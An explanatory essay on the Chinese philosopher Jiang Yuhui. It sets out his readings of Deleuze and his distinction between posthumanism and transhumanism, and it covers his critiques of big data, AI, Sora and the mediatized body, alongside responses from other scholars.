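# Jiang Yuhui on posthumanism, intelligent machines and transhumanism

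## Who Jiang Yuhui is, and what posthumanism and transhumanism mean

Jiang Yuhui (姜宇辉, born 1976) is a Chinese philosopher from Shanghai who works on contemporary French philosophy, film and media. He is a professor at East China Normal University and has translated two books by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze (1925–1995), one of them co-written with the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. In essays since 2019, Jiang has repeatedly worried that the human subject, the one who experiences, judges and acts, is losing its place as people come to live through data, digital images and artificial intelligence.

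The worry is part of a wider debate about posthumanism and transhumanism, two terms for a break with the traditional idea of the human being. Posthumanists think that idea was wrong, while transhumanists mostly keep it and want to use technology to make people live up to it.

### Career and books

Jiang has a master's degree from the École normale supérieure in Paris and a doctorate in philosophy from Fudan University in Shanghai, according to Zhang Yaoqian's 2024 newspaper profile and interview, *姜宇辉：在践行中找到人生的意义* ("Jiang Yuhui: Finding the Meaning of Life in Practice"). He was a professor in East China Normal University's philosophy department in 2019 and had moved to its School of Politics and International Relations by 2023. He is executive deputy director of the university's institute for "singularity politics" (the singularity is the imagined point at which machine intelligence surpasses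 human intelligence), and he edits the Chinese edition of the magazine *New Philosopher*.

He has translated *A Thousand Plateaus*, in which Deleuze and Guattari describe bodies, languages and societies as shifting combinations of forces, and *Proust and Signs*, Deleuze's study of the novelist. His own books include 《德勒兹身体美学研究》 ("A Study of Deleuze's Aesthetics of the Body") and 《画与真》 ("Painting and Truth").

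Jiang told Zhang that this early research was drawn from books and confined to the study. He changed course after he met Wu Guanjun, a colleague at his university, and Lan Jiang of Nanjing University, who could make difficult texts enjoyable for an audience. Jiang reckoned that a paper might get 20 readers, a lecture 200 listeners, and a video of the lecture 20,000 viewers. He started recording popular philosophy courses and turned to the films he watched, the video games he played and the music he listened to every day. He thinks games have become a new public space as the traditional one declines, and that music can help rebuild ties between people who are increasingly alone.

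Jiang's 2024 book, 《黑噪音、白噪音与幽灵之声》 ("Black Noise, White Noise and Ghostly Voices"), is a philosophy of sound. He replaces "language" with "sound" in Martin Heidegger's sentence that language is the house of being. Language leans towards abstract meaning, he argues, whereas sound is bodily and material, and comes from wind and water as well as from people. He finds Heidegger's version somewhat too centred on human existence, a complaint many posthumanists would share. But Jiang also wants to protect human experience. He distinguishes a landscape, which people know through their bodies and memories and feel they belong to, from a "spectacle", the French theorist Guy Debord's word for a society of images. He thinks daily life is turning into a spectacle of digital pictures, virtual spaces and codes controlled by algorithms.

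He is similarly divided about AI. He calls himself rather pessimistic about technology, and he told Zhang that AI and big data still work with capitalism to alienate and exploit people. ChatGPT seems to him a healthy partner for asking questions, as long as people keep responsibility for original thought. He suggests that people fear AI partly because they imagine it as a domineering male rival. Drawing on feminist philosophers, he says one could instead imagine it as a mother, who makes room for her children and for what they may become. Humanity might be born again through AI, painfully, as every child is born crying. Jiang said this thought had made him a little more optimistic that year. He presented the image as work still to do, and he did not explain in the interview what would make an actual AI system behave like a mother.

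### One implant, three views

Humanism, in this debate, is a view of the human being as separate from animals and machines, able to govern itself by reason, and the measure of everything else. Jiang describes the core of this view in *相信此世* (2023) ("Believing in This World"), an essay on Deleuze and the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. He writes that from Plato's remarks on being one's own master to Kant's definition of enlightenment, a subject was someone who reflects on life through reason, chooses a path and controls their own fate. Modern philosophers started instead with an individual who arrives by pure chance in a world he or she did not choose. Jiang describes this change as a passage from autonomy to dependency.

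The differences between the views are easier to see with a hypothetical brain implant that records what its owner lives through and plays it back on request. Interfaces that link brains to machines already exist. Tan Yong (2024), in *对脑机接口技术引发“主体消失”的哲学分析* (a philosophical analysis of brain–computer interfaces and the "disappearance of the subject"), recalls that Juliano Pinto, a paralysed football fan, made the first kick of the 2014 World Cup in an exoskeleton that he controlled through such an interface. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves for movement, have used interfaces to type by thought.

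Those are repairs, and a humanist can welcome the memory implant as one too. It helps a patient whose memory is failing, and it remains a tool as long as the patient still decides what the memories mean and what to do about them.

Transhumanists would not limit the implant to patients. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and weak memory, and even a healthy memory is weak compared with what a chip could store. According to the anthropologist Abou Farman's *Transhumanism* (2022), the movement's central claim is that the mind reduces to its biochemistry and, more fundamentally, to information. If this is true, the mind need not stay in the brain, and the implant is a first step towards moving it elsewhere.

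Posthumanism is a family of views that deny that the human being is the separate, self-governing centre and measure of everything else. A posthumanist would therefore doubt the assumption, shared by humanists and transhumanists, that a person is already complete before a device is added to help. People have always used writing, pictures and each other to remember. So the posthumanist asks other questions about the implant: who owns the recordings, whose memory counts as normal, and what kind of person grows up with such a device. Asking these questions doesn't require being for or against the implant.

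Tan has a more serious worry, close to Jiang's, that interfaces might make the subject disappear. Tan describes three ways this could happen. In Hegel's terms, machine intelligence could take over the human role in the development of spirit. Michel Foucault expected the figure of "man" to vanish when the modern order of knowledge collapsed, and interfaces could speed up that collapse. Or they could erase what Tan, following Slavoj Žižek, calls the core of being born human. Other Chinese scholars Tan cites are more hopeful and speak of a "new evolution" of the knowing subject. Better hardware will not settle this disagreement, which is about whether a person who thinks through a machine has gained an ability or given up their position as the subject.

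### Why people confuse the two words

Transhumanists and posthumanists mean different things by "the posthuman". The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter, in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, traces the confusion to the word "posthumanism", which can be divided in two places. "Posthuman-ism" is talk about a being that comes after the human, while "post-humanism" is thought that comes after humanism. Transhumanists fit the first reading, because they look forward to a posthuman no longer defined by present human biology. Herbrechter says they think they know "where we need to go" and ask only how to get there.

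Herbrechter's critical posthumanism falls under the second reading. Its supporters do not want to replace human beings. They accept humanism's moral and scientific achievements but object to the way it defines humans as radically different from animals and technical objects. Herbrechter uses the posthuman mainly as a device for argument, a reminder that people have not agreed on what being human is. He concedes that other critical posthumanists, such as the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, treat the posthuman as more real than he does.

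This makes transhumanism philosophically the more conservative of the two, however drastic its plans for the body. Lin Wei (2024) writes in *弗兰肯斯坦怪物的银幕显影*, a study of bodies in Western science-fiction films, that transhumanists continue the tradition of liberal humanism and use technology to extend the agency and will of the self, while critical posthumanists move the human away from the centre. A person who gets the implant to become a better version of herself is following a very old humanist ideal.

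Even careful writers switch between the two senses. The media scholar Hu Yong (2023), in *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* ("Transhumans, Posthumans and Possible Human Alienation"), begins with much the same distinction as Lin, calling transhumanism the heir of humanism and posthumanism a sign of its crisis. A few pages later, Hu defines posthumanism as the growing together of humans and intelligent technology, a state in which how a being processes information matters but its body does not. This definition is nearly the same as the doctrine Farman attributes to transhumanists.

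Transhumanism in Chinese is 超人类主义, roughly "beyond-human-ism". Posthumanism is 后人类主义, roughly "after-human-ism", which is as ambiguous as the English word because a reader can divide it in the same two places. Dai Yuchen (2024), in *技术奇点及其限度* ("Technological Singularity and Its Limitations"), uses dashes to mark the division and so distinguishes three positions: transhuman-ism, posthuman-ism and post-humanism. Dai teaches at the same school as Jiang and, like him, looks to a "negative" subject for what might survive the singularity, though Dai reaches this idea through psychoanalysis.

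### How Su Chensheng draws the line

In *后人类社会图景与人工智能* ("Post-human Social Landscapes and Artificial Intelligence"), Li Hengwei and Wang Haosheng (2020) sorted the field by technology, describing three posthuman societies: one of automated industry, one of cyborgs (beings that are part organism and part machine), and one beyond the singularity. They also held that most posthumanists see technology as the key to reaching a posthuman society. This is true of transhumanists but poorly describes the critics Herbrechter has in mind.

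Su Chensheng, a doctoral student at Renmin University of China, instead starts by asking what place each view gives to the human being. In *分道而行* ("Diverging Paths", 2024), Su identifies three stances, which together include six positions.

| Stance in Su's classification | Positions |
|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism (humans at the centre) | Humanistic transhumanism; technological transhumanism; pessimistic technological posthumanism |
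| Anti-anthropocentrism (against humans at the centre) | Humanistic posthumanism; humanistic-technological posthumanism |
| Non-anthropocentrism (no longer organised around humans) | Optimistic technological posthumanism |

Both kinds of transhumanism fall in the first row, which agrees with Lin and Herbrechter. Surprisingly, one kind of posthumanism does too. The likely reason is that people who dread a posthuman future do so because they still think the human being is the thing to save. If so, someone can fear technology and still be a humanist. This matters when reading Jiang, who calls himself a pessimist and wants humanity to keep control of the future.

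Jiang discusses posthumanism by name in *不可触摸的伤痛* ("Untouchable Trauma", 2019), an essay on film and touch. The same issue of the journal included *寻求肯定性科技后人类主义* ("Searching for Affirmative Technological Posthumanism", 2019) by the American critic N. Katherine Hayles. Jiang sees three turns in the philosophy of film since the mid-twentieth century: psychoanalysis, then Deleuze's philosophy of life, then posthumanism. He says that in Deleuze, the subject is only a surface effect that arises with the flow of images. Posthumanists and accelerationists (who want to speed up technological and capitalist change) treat subjectivity as out of date. Jiang wants to rebuild it by returning to phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that begins from lived experience.

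### Intensity

Jiang's case against big data rests on Deleuze's concept of intensity, a difference of degree or force that someone or something feels, that produces change, and that is lost when divided into countable units. Temperature is the usual example. Adding two litres of water at 20 degrees to two more at 20 degrees makes four litres, still at 20 degrees. Deleuze built a general theory on such cases in *Difference and Repetition* (1968). He argued that differences of level, as between hot and cold air, set things in motion, and that the stable objects people measure are what the motion leaves behind. An accurate thermometer reading still leaves out the shock of jumping into cold water. Similarly, the memory implant could store the date, the faces and every word of a funeral, but on Deleuze's view it would not store the force of the day.

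In *相信此世* Jiang explains that Deleuze also understands time this way. For Deleuze, the present is a "contraction" that pulls neighbouring moments together with varying intensity, giving rhythm to an even line of instants. The contraction can also slacken, which Deleuze describes as fatigue. He treats this fatigue as a temporary decline before life creates something again, but Jiang wants to dwell on it longer.

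That preference separates Jiang from most readers of Deleuze, who see Deleuze as a philosopher of affirmation. Jiang cites the critic Alberto Toscano's complaint that such readers have turned Deleuze into an apologist for the age of networks and new media. He then looks for negativity in Deleuze, meaning what resists being made positive, useful or countable. Much of what he finds is temporary. When Deleuze praises the Italian dramatist Carmelo Bene for cutting history, structure and constants out of a play, the cuts only make room for more invention. But in his second book on cinema, Deleuze writes that thought is powerless before an intolerable world, and there Jiang finds a break that further creation does not repair. The subject that emerges from this break is vulnerable and does not control its own fate, but it is still a subject. Jiang admits that Deleuze never adopts Kierkegaard's bottomless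 "abyss" as a foundation, and the reading is best taken as Jiang's own philosophy, developed through Deleuze's texts.

He applied these ideas to technology in other essays. *元宇宙中的脆弱主体* (2022) concerns the vulnerable subject in the metaverse, the shared virtual world that technology companies were then promoting. *消失的影像* (2023) ("Vanishing Images") discusses digital cinema and the disappearance of reality. *作为后电影的Sora影像* (2024) ("Sora as Post Cinema") discusses OpenAI's video generator. *AI,大数据与强度机器* (2024) ("AI, Big Data and Intensive Machine") addresses AI most directly, tracing intensity from a creative force to the measured force of classical physics and finally to electricity. Jiang also wrote essays on the body and the persona.

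## What AI and big data do to the human subject

Jiang set out his main argument about AI in "AI, Big Data and Intensive Machine", when ChatGPT was little more than a year old. Generative AI depends on very large collections of data, so Jiang looks to the history of data to explain what systems like ChatGPT are and where they are heading. Enthusiasts say that the quantity of data increased until a new quality appeared, in machines that can write and converse. Jiang suspects that data also gradually lost their initial intensity, and that the human subject gradually disappeared in front of them.

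Jiang Yuhui takes the unusual view that people also lose something as technology evolves. Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, describes the common picture of this evolution as a ladder from the programmable computer, through machine learning and models that follow instructions, to superintelligence. Yang objects that AI does not develop continuously in this way.

### The history of data

Jiang's history begins with "intensive data" (强度性数据). "Data" is Latin for "things given", and Deleuze wrote in *Difference and Repetition* that difference is what gives the given. If Jiang is following Deleuze here, which is an inference, intensive data would be whatever strikes a person before anyone sorts it into units, such as a sudden noise or the cold of the water. That would explain how Jiang can say that data once had an intensity and lost it.

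In 2007 the computer scientist Jim Gray called science driven by data the "fourth paradigm". In Gray's account, scientists first described what they observed, then built theories, then ran computer simulations. In the fourth paradigm, instruments collect enormous amounts of data, which researchers search with software. An astronomer may query a database of the sky without looking through a telescope, but she still needs a question to ask.

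The "data deluge" threatened even that role. In a 2008 article in *Wired*, the editor Chris Anderson argued that with enough data, correlations would replace theories and scientists could stop making hypotheses. If he was right, science doesn't need people to be struck by anything or wonder about it, though they still appear as entries in the data. Jiang's keywords for the essay include "datafied subject" and "information power".

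Bai Huiren and Guo Zhuorui also criticize Anderson's claim. In *当代社会科学研究中的解释非正义* ("Hermeneutical Injustice in Contemporary Social Science Research"), they attack the "big data hubris" of researchers who think digital methods can replace older social science. They argue that disadvantaged groups missing from the datasets are also missing from the explanations society uses to understand itself. They want researchers to admit the limits of big data and draw on other kinds of knowledge. More complete datasets would reduce this problem but worsen the one Jiang describes, because even more of life would exist as data.

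### From creative force to electricity

Jiang traces a second history, that of intensity. Intensity begins as a creative force, becomes the measured force of classical physics, and ends as completely tamed electrical power in the control society.

Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, illustrates the middle step. It says that a force equals the mass of a body multiplied by the acceleration it receives. Physicists therefore treat a gust of wind and an angry shove as the same force if they have the same size and direction. Leaving out differences such as the anger is very useful in physics.

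Jiang's discussion of electricity probably draws on the French philosopher and novelist Tristan Garcia, whom he names beside Deleuze as a guide to intensity. Garcia's *The Life Intense* (2016) starts with the electrical entertainments of the eighteenth century, in which a guest might kiss an electrified woman and receive a spark. Electricity seemed to be the force of life, and it gave Europeans a new ideal, the intense person. Engineers later brought electricity into homes and metered it. The symbol for electric current, *I*, comes from the French *intensité*.

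In a short essay of 1990, Deleuze used the term "control society" for what was replacing the schools, factories and prisons that Foucault had studied. Control works on people wherever they go, without enclosing them as those institutions do. Belshaw, in *What promised to liberate us instead helps to control us*, lists its instruments as access codes, digital identities and continuous monitoring, which turn individuals into "dividuals", fragments of data that others track and sort. Suzanne (2026), in *Limites et conditions de la subjectivité à l'ère du capitalisme ontopolitique*, adds recommendation algorithms and the modulation of affects, meaning the continuous adjustment of what people feel.

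The idea of modulation helps explain Jiang's electrical image. A dimmer switch sets the level of the current without stopping it. Similarly, a video platform needs to hold its users' excitement at a level that keeps them watching. This would explain why Jiang thinks the affirmative intensity of life is now in difficulty, since someone who responds to the control society by demanding more life and excitement is asking for what the platforms already sell.

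### A run reduced to heart-rate data

Suppose a woman runs for an hour on a cold morning. The air hurts her lungs, a dog frightens her halfway, and near the end she feels she could go on for ever. Her watch records her heart rate every second and displays an average of 150 beats per minute. It would display the same average for a steady hour at 150 as for half an hour at 130 followed by half an hour at 170.

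The full curve would distinguish those two runs, but not fear of the dog from a joyful sprint if both raised her heart rate to 170. More sensors might tell them apart. *从"去蔽"到"挖掘"* ("From 'Unverborgenheit' to 'Mining'"), an article on technology and life, describes this extension of data collection, in which big data first "mined" what people did with their bodies and then their mental life, while users went from passively going along to eagerly cooperating. But on Jiang's view, the force of the morning isn't an item that could be added to the record, however long it gets.

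The example illustrates each stage of his history. The cold in her lungs is intensive data. A coach who studies the curve to find out why she tires is working in the spirit of the fourth paradigm. When a company pools the curves of millions of runners and predicts her next result, neither she nor the coach has to understand anything. If the watch then beeps at 165 and she slows down, the data are controlling her run, and she has entered the control society.

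### The intensity of death

Jiang writes that since the intensity of life is struggling, philosophers should "perhaps" turn to the negative intensity of death. In the essay's abstract he names three routes: Garcia's speculative realism, Deleuze's body without organs and Foucault's lethal machine.

Speculative realism is a loose movement of philosophers, named after a 2007 workshop in London, who hold that thought can reach a reality independent of human beings. Garcia sets out his version in *Form and Object* (2011), where he defines a thing as the difference between what is in it and what it is in. A run, for example, has heartbeats and steps in it, and is itself in a training plan, a database and the runner's life, but it is not identical with any of these. Garcia thus avoids reducing the thing to its data without claiming that it has a hidden core. The connection with death is less obvious.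 It may come from *The Life Intense*, where people chase intensity through variety, acceleration and first experiences until succeeding becomes routine and the intensity dies.

The body without organs fits Jiang's phrase much better. Deleuze and Guattari took the expression from the writer Antonin Artaud. It means a body whose parts have stopped doing their assigned jobs, and in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) they call it the model of death and give it an intensity of zero. Every feeling rises from this zero and falls back towards it, so living people pass through small deaths all the time. This zero is closer to the moment when the runner is so exhausted that her pace, legs and lungs no longer work together than to the heart rate of zero that means she has died. In *A Thousand Plateaus* they warn readers against emptying the body too fast, with the drug addict as an example. Jiang, who translated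 the book, presumably knows that pursuing an intensity of death can easily lead to actual death.

Foucault's lethal machine could refer to two parts of his work. In 1963 he published a study of the novelist Raymond Roussel, whose *Locus Solus* features a scientist who injects corpses with a chemical that makes them repeat the most important moments of their lives. Someone who watches such a perfect replay knows that the person is gone. The memory implant could produce a similar scene after its owner's death. Jiang may instead mean the power over life that Foucault described in 1976, which manages health, birth rates and lifespans and no longer applies to people once they die. For example, an insurer can reward the runner for each healthy kilometre only while she is alive.

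That limit is weaker than it was in 1976. Actuaries have long counted deaths, and companies can now train a chatbot on a dead person's messages. Jiang could answer that the actuaries have only counted deaths and the companies have only copied a voice, and that nobody can do another person's dying for them. This is a good reason to think that mortality belongs to the subject, but it gives little guidance on how to act, since a person can accept that she will die and still not know what to do about her insurer's database.

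In another essay, *作为媒介的Persona* ("Persona as Medium"), Jiang (2024) traces the persona from the Greek mask to the online avatar. Modern people perform their feelings, and he considers three remedies for the moral trouble this causes: neuroscience, philosophy as therapy, and the small feelings that pass between people. He then proposes friendship and "negative community" as a fourth line of thought. For the French writer Maurice Blanchot, a negative community has no shared identity or project, and its members are bound by their exposure to one another's deaths. If Jiang means something similar, the subject he hopes to save is less solitary than the AI essay alone suggests.

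### Images that disappear

Jiang had already applied this turn to negativity to digital cinema in "Vanishing Images", published a few months before the AI essay. There he distinguishes three kinds of disappearance. Digital technology makes reality disappear in a way he calls absolute and passive, meaning that it happens to everyone and leaves nothing outside. The French theorists Paul Virilio and Jean Baudrillard both respond with an active and relative disappearance, in which one slips out of the system from inside. Virilio, for example, wrote about brief absences of mind, as when a child at breakfast drops a cup and cannot say what happened. Jiang thinks such strategies fail because they need a subject who can slip away, and the subject is disappearing too.

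Jiang finds a third disappearance, an absolute negation, hinted at in both writers, and he connects the three with techniques of digital film. Computationalism (the idea that everything is at bottom computation) and effects that fuse filmed and generated material are on one side. Critique from within the digital medium and images whose elements stay separate are on the other. For example, a film might leave the join between an actor and a generated background visible. The viewer notices the gap and has to interpret it, which is perhaps how Jiang expects subjectivity to return. This is a modest form of rebuilding that depends on audiences wanting to see the join.

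Sora, OpenAI's video generator, made the joins harder to see. In "Sora as Post Cinema", Jiang asks whether it is a tool for artists or a scientific model of the world. People were describing it both ways. In OpenAI's *Sora: first impressions* (2024), the director Paul Trillo says that Sora is strongest when it shows "new and impossible ideas". In Xinmin Weekly (2024), by contrast, the computer scientist Xiao Yanghua of Fudan University pointed to its lifelike modelling of complex phenomena and said that traditional models struggle with something as complex as fluid mechanics. The magazine also reported that Sora followed the expected physical rules when prompted for a scene that does not exist in the real world.

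Jiang argues that Sora, as art, suits "post-cinema". In *Speculation, Transition, and the Passing of Post-cinema*, Denson (2016) explains that this term grew out of theories of loss, such as the end of celluloid and of the photograph as a physical trace, though Denson also uses it to speculate about the future. Jiang thinks post-cinema has a "neo-baroque" problem, which is critics' term for spectacle that spills over every frame and has no centre. He thinks Sora makes this problem worse, even though its coherence, which keeps objects stable from one frame to the next, looks like a solution. His reason is probably that a smooth, consistent world can go on for ever without anyone having a reason to show it.

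His alternative rests on a "double recursion". A recursive process takes its own results as its next starting point, roughly as Sora does when it begins with visual noise and removes some of it at each step until a video appears. This repeated correction towards coherence could be the first recursion. Jiang finds a "negative potential" in the second, which may turn back on the process itself and expose what coherence leaves out. This second recursion would make Sora's video a "weak image" (弱影像). The English abstract uses "poor image", the artist Hito Steyerl's term for the degraded copies that circulate online. Sora's pictures are sharp, so their weakness must be something else, perhaps their lack of any claim to have witnessed something.

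One can accept Deleuze's philosophy without reaching this conclusion. In the same journal issue, Xie Zhoupu sees Deleuze's theory of time continuing in Sora, whereas Jiang looks for a break. Xie compares Sora's attention mechanism, which relates parts of a video to each other, to the "contraction" that forms the present in Deleuze, and compares the model's internal space of possible images to Deleuze's pure past. Xie considers Sora's images a third type, after the two that Deleuze described in his cinema books.

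OpenAI has since discontinued Sora to concentrate on agents and programming, as Wright reported on a film-makers' forum in *The Demise of Sora and Why It Matters*. *The lessons from Sora's death?*, a column in Financial Times Chinese, argued that AI storytelling needs causal links between events more than extra pixels. This supports Jiang's suspicion of visual coherence, but the column's remedy is better plotting with AI's help, which requires no absolute negation.

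### Does measurement remove intensity?

A thermometer takes a little heat from a bath but leaves it almost as hot as before. Physicists also use differences of intensity to predict change. For example, heat passes through a wall at a rate proportional to the temperature difference between its two sides. This flow evens out the difference whether or not anyone measures it. Deleuze agrees that intensity cancels itself in the things it produces, and nothing in his account makes measurement the cause.

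Hegel held that intensive and extensive magnitude are two forms of the same quantity, so that a degree of heat also exists as the length of a column of mercury. Xu Yingjin (2021), in *数字拜物教* ("Number Fetishism"), draws on Hegel and on Marx's theory of commodities to explain "involution", the Chinese catchword for exhausting and pointless competition. Xu blames the logic of capital, under which people pursue numbers as if they had value in themselves. On this account, the runner's trouble starts when she runs for the sake of the number.

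Jordan Etkin's "The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification" (2016) gives experimental evidence for a version of this. In six experiments on activities such as walking and reading, measuring an activity made people do more of it but enjoy it less, because attention to output made it feel like work. The cause was psychological, though, so a runner who never looked at her watch would presumably enjoy her run as much as she would without it.

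Numbers can also make an experience more intense. A runner who sees that she is ten seconds from her personal record may feel the last minute more strongly than any other. Lushetich (2026), in *What is Data Art?*, argues that data are never simply raw material and discusses artists who turn data into something people can experience. One of them, Hasan Elahi, began publishing his own movements after the FBI wrongly investigated him. Video games are an even harder case for Jiang, because every object in them is computed data, yet he told Zhang that they offer people a richer way to express and realise themselves.

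Phenomenology, to which Jiang wants to return, does not clearly support him either. In *哲学家会被取代吗？* ("Will Philosophers Be Replaced?"), Wu Chengcheng defends ChatGPT's reliance on big data with Edmund Husserl's theory of horizons, according to which every experience includes expectations about what else there is to perceive. Wu thinks the systems lack a flowing structure of time and a world model that can develop, which is a fault in their design rather than an argument against relying on data.

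Measurement by itself mostly fails to record intensity. But it can help remove intensity when people, companies or devices use the record to shape the next experience to fit it. Jiang's argument is much stronger as a criticism of control than as a history in which data decay as they accumulate.

### From chatbots to agents

That version of the argument applies well to the AI agents of 2026, which act on a user's behalf. ChatGPT in early 2024 mainly answered questions, and users still had to act on the answers themselves. The runner could ignore the beep at 165, but an agent with access to her watch, calendar and bank account could respond to a bad week of data by withdrawing her from a race and booking a physiotherapist.

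Other parts of the essay need revision. Jiang's image of tamed electricity describes a tool, but Yang counts the change from tool to agent as one of the breaks in AI's development. An agent chooses steps that its user did not foresee, so who is acting now matters as much as what the data leave out. Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026), in *社会生产的自动化及其后果* ("The Automation of Social Production and Its Consequences"), see more continuity. They treat AI as a stage in the automation that began with the industrial revolution and has now reached the production of meaning, and they fear relationships with "pressure but no density". An agent that writes its owner's birthday messages would be a small example. But an agent that fills in her tax return might free an afternoon for running, and Jiang does not show that this would make her less of a subject.

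## The body between human and technology

Jiang calls the process by which people come to live and perceive their bodies through images and technical media the "mediatization of the body" (身体的媒介化). For example, a runner who checks her pace on a watch gradually learns to picture her body through the watch. Jiang (2026) examines this process in his essay *分身，抑或分心* ("Fragmentation or Distraction"), moving from the mediated body to a "negative subject".

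The Chinese title is a play on words. *Fenshen* (分身) literally means dividing the body, and also means a double, such as the copies the Monkey King makes from his hairs in *Journey to the West*. *Fenxin* (分心), dividing the heart or mind, ordinarily means being distracted. Someone who answers messages during a video meeting does both, with her face in the meeting, her hands in another conversation, and her mind moving between them. Jiang looks for a form of subjectivity in this divided state, which critics of digital life usually regard as damage.

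### The body as a picture

Jiang starts with the relation between body, image and medium. He may have taken these three terms from the art historian Hans Belting, who organised *An Anthropology of Images* (2001) around them. Belting argues that an image needs a medium to carry it and a living body to see and remember it. He discusses skulls from Neolithic Jericho, which people covered with plaster faces to give the dead a face among the living.

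For Jiang, the concept of body image, or how people picture their own bodies, ties the three together. Media have always played a part in it, because people can see their own faces only in a mirror, in water or in a picture.

Jiang's second step is to warn that, throughout history, body images have risked becoming abstract signs, as when a king's head on a coin comes to stand for an amount of money. In discussing consumer and digital society, he refers to Jean Baudrillard and the American philosopher Susan Bordo. Baudrillard argued in *The Consumer Society* (1970) that people manage their bodies like investments and display them as signs of status. In *Unbearable Weight* (1993), Bordo interpreted the slender body as a sign of self-control in a culture that also tells people to indulge themselves.

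Such signs can do physical harm. Anne Becker's team surveyed schoolgirls in Fiji in 1995, just after television reached their region, and a second group in 1998. None of the girls in the 1995 group said they had made themselves vomit to control their weight, but 11 per cent of the 1998 group said they had. The groups were small, and Becker had no comparison group without television, so the results suggest but don't prove that television caused the change.

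Beauty filters bring the sign even closer to the face. *The Digital Mask on Social Media* (Castelló-Mayo and López-Gómez, 2023) describes them as masks that spread among young people when the pandemic moved social life online. The software typically locates points on the user's face and shifts them towards a preset pattern. It does this live, so the user sees the corrected face as if in a mirror.

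### Image and schema in a video game

In *Négocier avec un corps virtuel*, a study of bodies in video games, Delbouille describes a player who avoids an obstacle, runs and jumps. A few notes of music signal that the jump has failed, and the player sees "my body" fall into the void.

The player's body image includes how she pictures herself and, while she identifies with the figure on the screen, how that figure looks. Her body schema is the practical, mostly unconscious sense of her body in action. It lets her press the button at the right moment while she thinks about the ledge. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher defines the body image as a system of perceptions, attitudes and beliefs about one's own body, and the schema as a system of sensory and motor capacities that works without needing to be monitored.

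Avatars can affect both. In a 2020 review of research on avatars and the self, Heng Shupeng and colleagues report many studies in which controlling an avatar changed players' self-concept. In a well-known 2007 experiment, Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson gave people avatars of different heights and had them bargain over money. Those with short avatars were about twice as likely to accept an unfair offer.

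In *Body Schema of Gaming*, Zhen and Li describe the practical side as a coupling of the player's body with a "game body". A body schema can extend into a game this way even when the game has no figure that looks like a body. In the strategy game *Age of Empires 2*, for example, players command whole settlements, and *Body as Battlefield* reports that skilled players perceive the possible actions in finer detail than novices and react more effectively.

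This helps explain Jiang's third step, which is to consider the body schema as a way out of the abstraction of images. He thinks the schema has more potential than images to hold the body together. A schema joins sight, touch, balance and tools in a single action, whereas an image shows the body from outside. The neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes, who gave the concept its classic form in 1911, thought that a woman's schema could extend to the feather in her hat. If so, a device can become part of a body without turning the body into a sign.

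Jiang objects that the schema presupposes a division between the normal and the pathological, which restricts this potential. The history of the concept suggests what he means. Head and Holmes developed it by studying patients with brain injuries. The phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty relied on the case of Schneider, a soldier wounded in the First World War, who could scratch a mosquito bite but could not point to the same spot when asked. Using Schneider's failure to reveal what other people do without effort means treating his body as an incomplete version of theirs.

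Suppose a player cannot use her hands and steers her avatar with a controller in her mouth. If the normal body schema is defined by playing with two thumbs, hers is a makeshift substitute. Georges Canguilhem argued in *The Normal and the Pathological* (1943) that a sick person still lives by norms, though different and narrower ones. Similarly, one could ask what the player's body can do with this device, and perhaps discover ways of playing that nobody with two working thumbs would try.

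The division is still useful. Ian Waterman lost all sense of touch and position below the neck after an illness at 19. He learned to walk again by watching his limbs and thinking about every movement, and he could fall if the lights went out. His new way of moving is an extraordinary achievement, but he had clearly lost something.

### The gap

Jiang's own proposal is to look for another "use" of the body in split selves and distraction, in the "oscillating" gap between humans and technology, and in the negative dimension that the unthought opens. These terms are very compressed, so any account of how they fit together involves some reconstruction.

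He calls the gap *écart*, a French term from Merleau-Ponty's late work. When someone's right hand touches her left, she can feel either hand as the one that touches. The roles can switch, but touching and being touched never quite coincide, and for Merleau-Ponty this small gap is part of having a living body.

The failed jump opens a similar gap. While the jump works, the player is the figure on the screen. When it fails, she says "I died", then complains that the thing wouldn't jump. In *Avatari*, Sandifer (2009) reserves the title word for the rebellious figure that players cannot quite control and that jumps into the pit despite them. By contrast, Rosa, Hürst and colleagues, in *Player-Avatar Link*, define the link as an experience of embodiment that arises when the avatar extends a player's perception and agency into the game. By their definition, the fall seems to weaken the link. On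 Jiang's view, if this reading is right, the fall gives the player a chance to notice herself.

Jiang's earlier essay on games, *Little Nightmare in a Vast Cosmos* (2022), supports this reading. He objects that early ecological studies of games, represented by Ian Bogost, neglected subjectivity in favour of operating systems and their materials. He then distinguishes "game feel", the designers' term for the sensation of responsive control, from "game experience", and concentrates on nightmare and suffering. In a horror game where a tiny figure hides from giants, good controls do not stop the player from feeling helpless, and Jiang seems more interested in that helplessness than in the player's skill.

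Jiang had found something similar in film in his 2019 essay on touch. He begins with Vivian Sobchack, for whom a film has a kind of body that belongs together with the viewer's, but he sees a possible rupture between the two bodies. He then turns to Laura Marks, who wrote about faded and decaying films, and takes from her the idea of a "dying image" that keeps subjectivity alive at the edge of that rupture.

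The word "use", which Jiang puts in quotation marks, may come from Giorgio Agamben's *The Use of Bodies* (2014). Agamben starts from Aristotle's description of the slave, whose work is the use of the body, and looks for a kind of use that is not aimed at making a product. Jiang may also have in mind Zhuangzi, whom he cites in his philosophy of sound. In one of Zhuangzi's stories, a crooked tree grows old because no carpenter can use it. A player who abandons her mission to stand on a hill and listen to the rain uses her body in roughly this way, although the game's designers probably put the hill there for players to enjoy.

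Other writers in the debate are less willing than Jiang to leave the gap open. In the same issue of the journal, Zhang Xianguang and Tian Lin draw on the French philosopher Michel Serres to return to humanism, and describe the human body as the source of all media and the place to which media return. Wei Meng and Ma Delin deny that a posthuman era has arrived. They recommend "slowing down", among other ways for people to keep what is their own while enhancing themselves, whereas Jiang's vulnerable subject has less of its own to keep.

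### Finitude

Finitude is the condition of being limited, above all by death and by having a vulnerable body. Jiang does not mention it in the abstract of the essay on the body, so its relevance to that essay is an inference. The woman in the video meeting can put her image in several windows, but she still has only one pair of eyes and one body, whose back hurts from sitting. These limits may become more noticeable to her as she adds more doubles.

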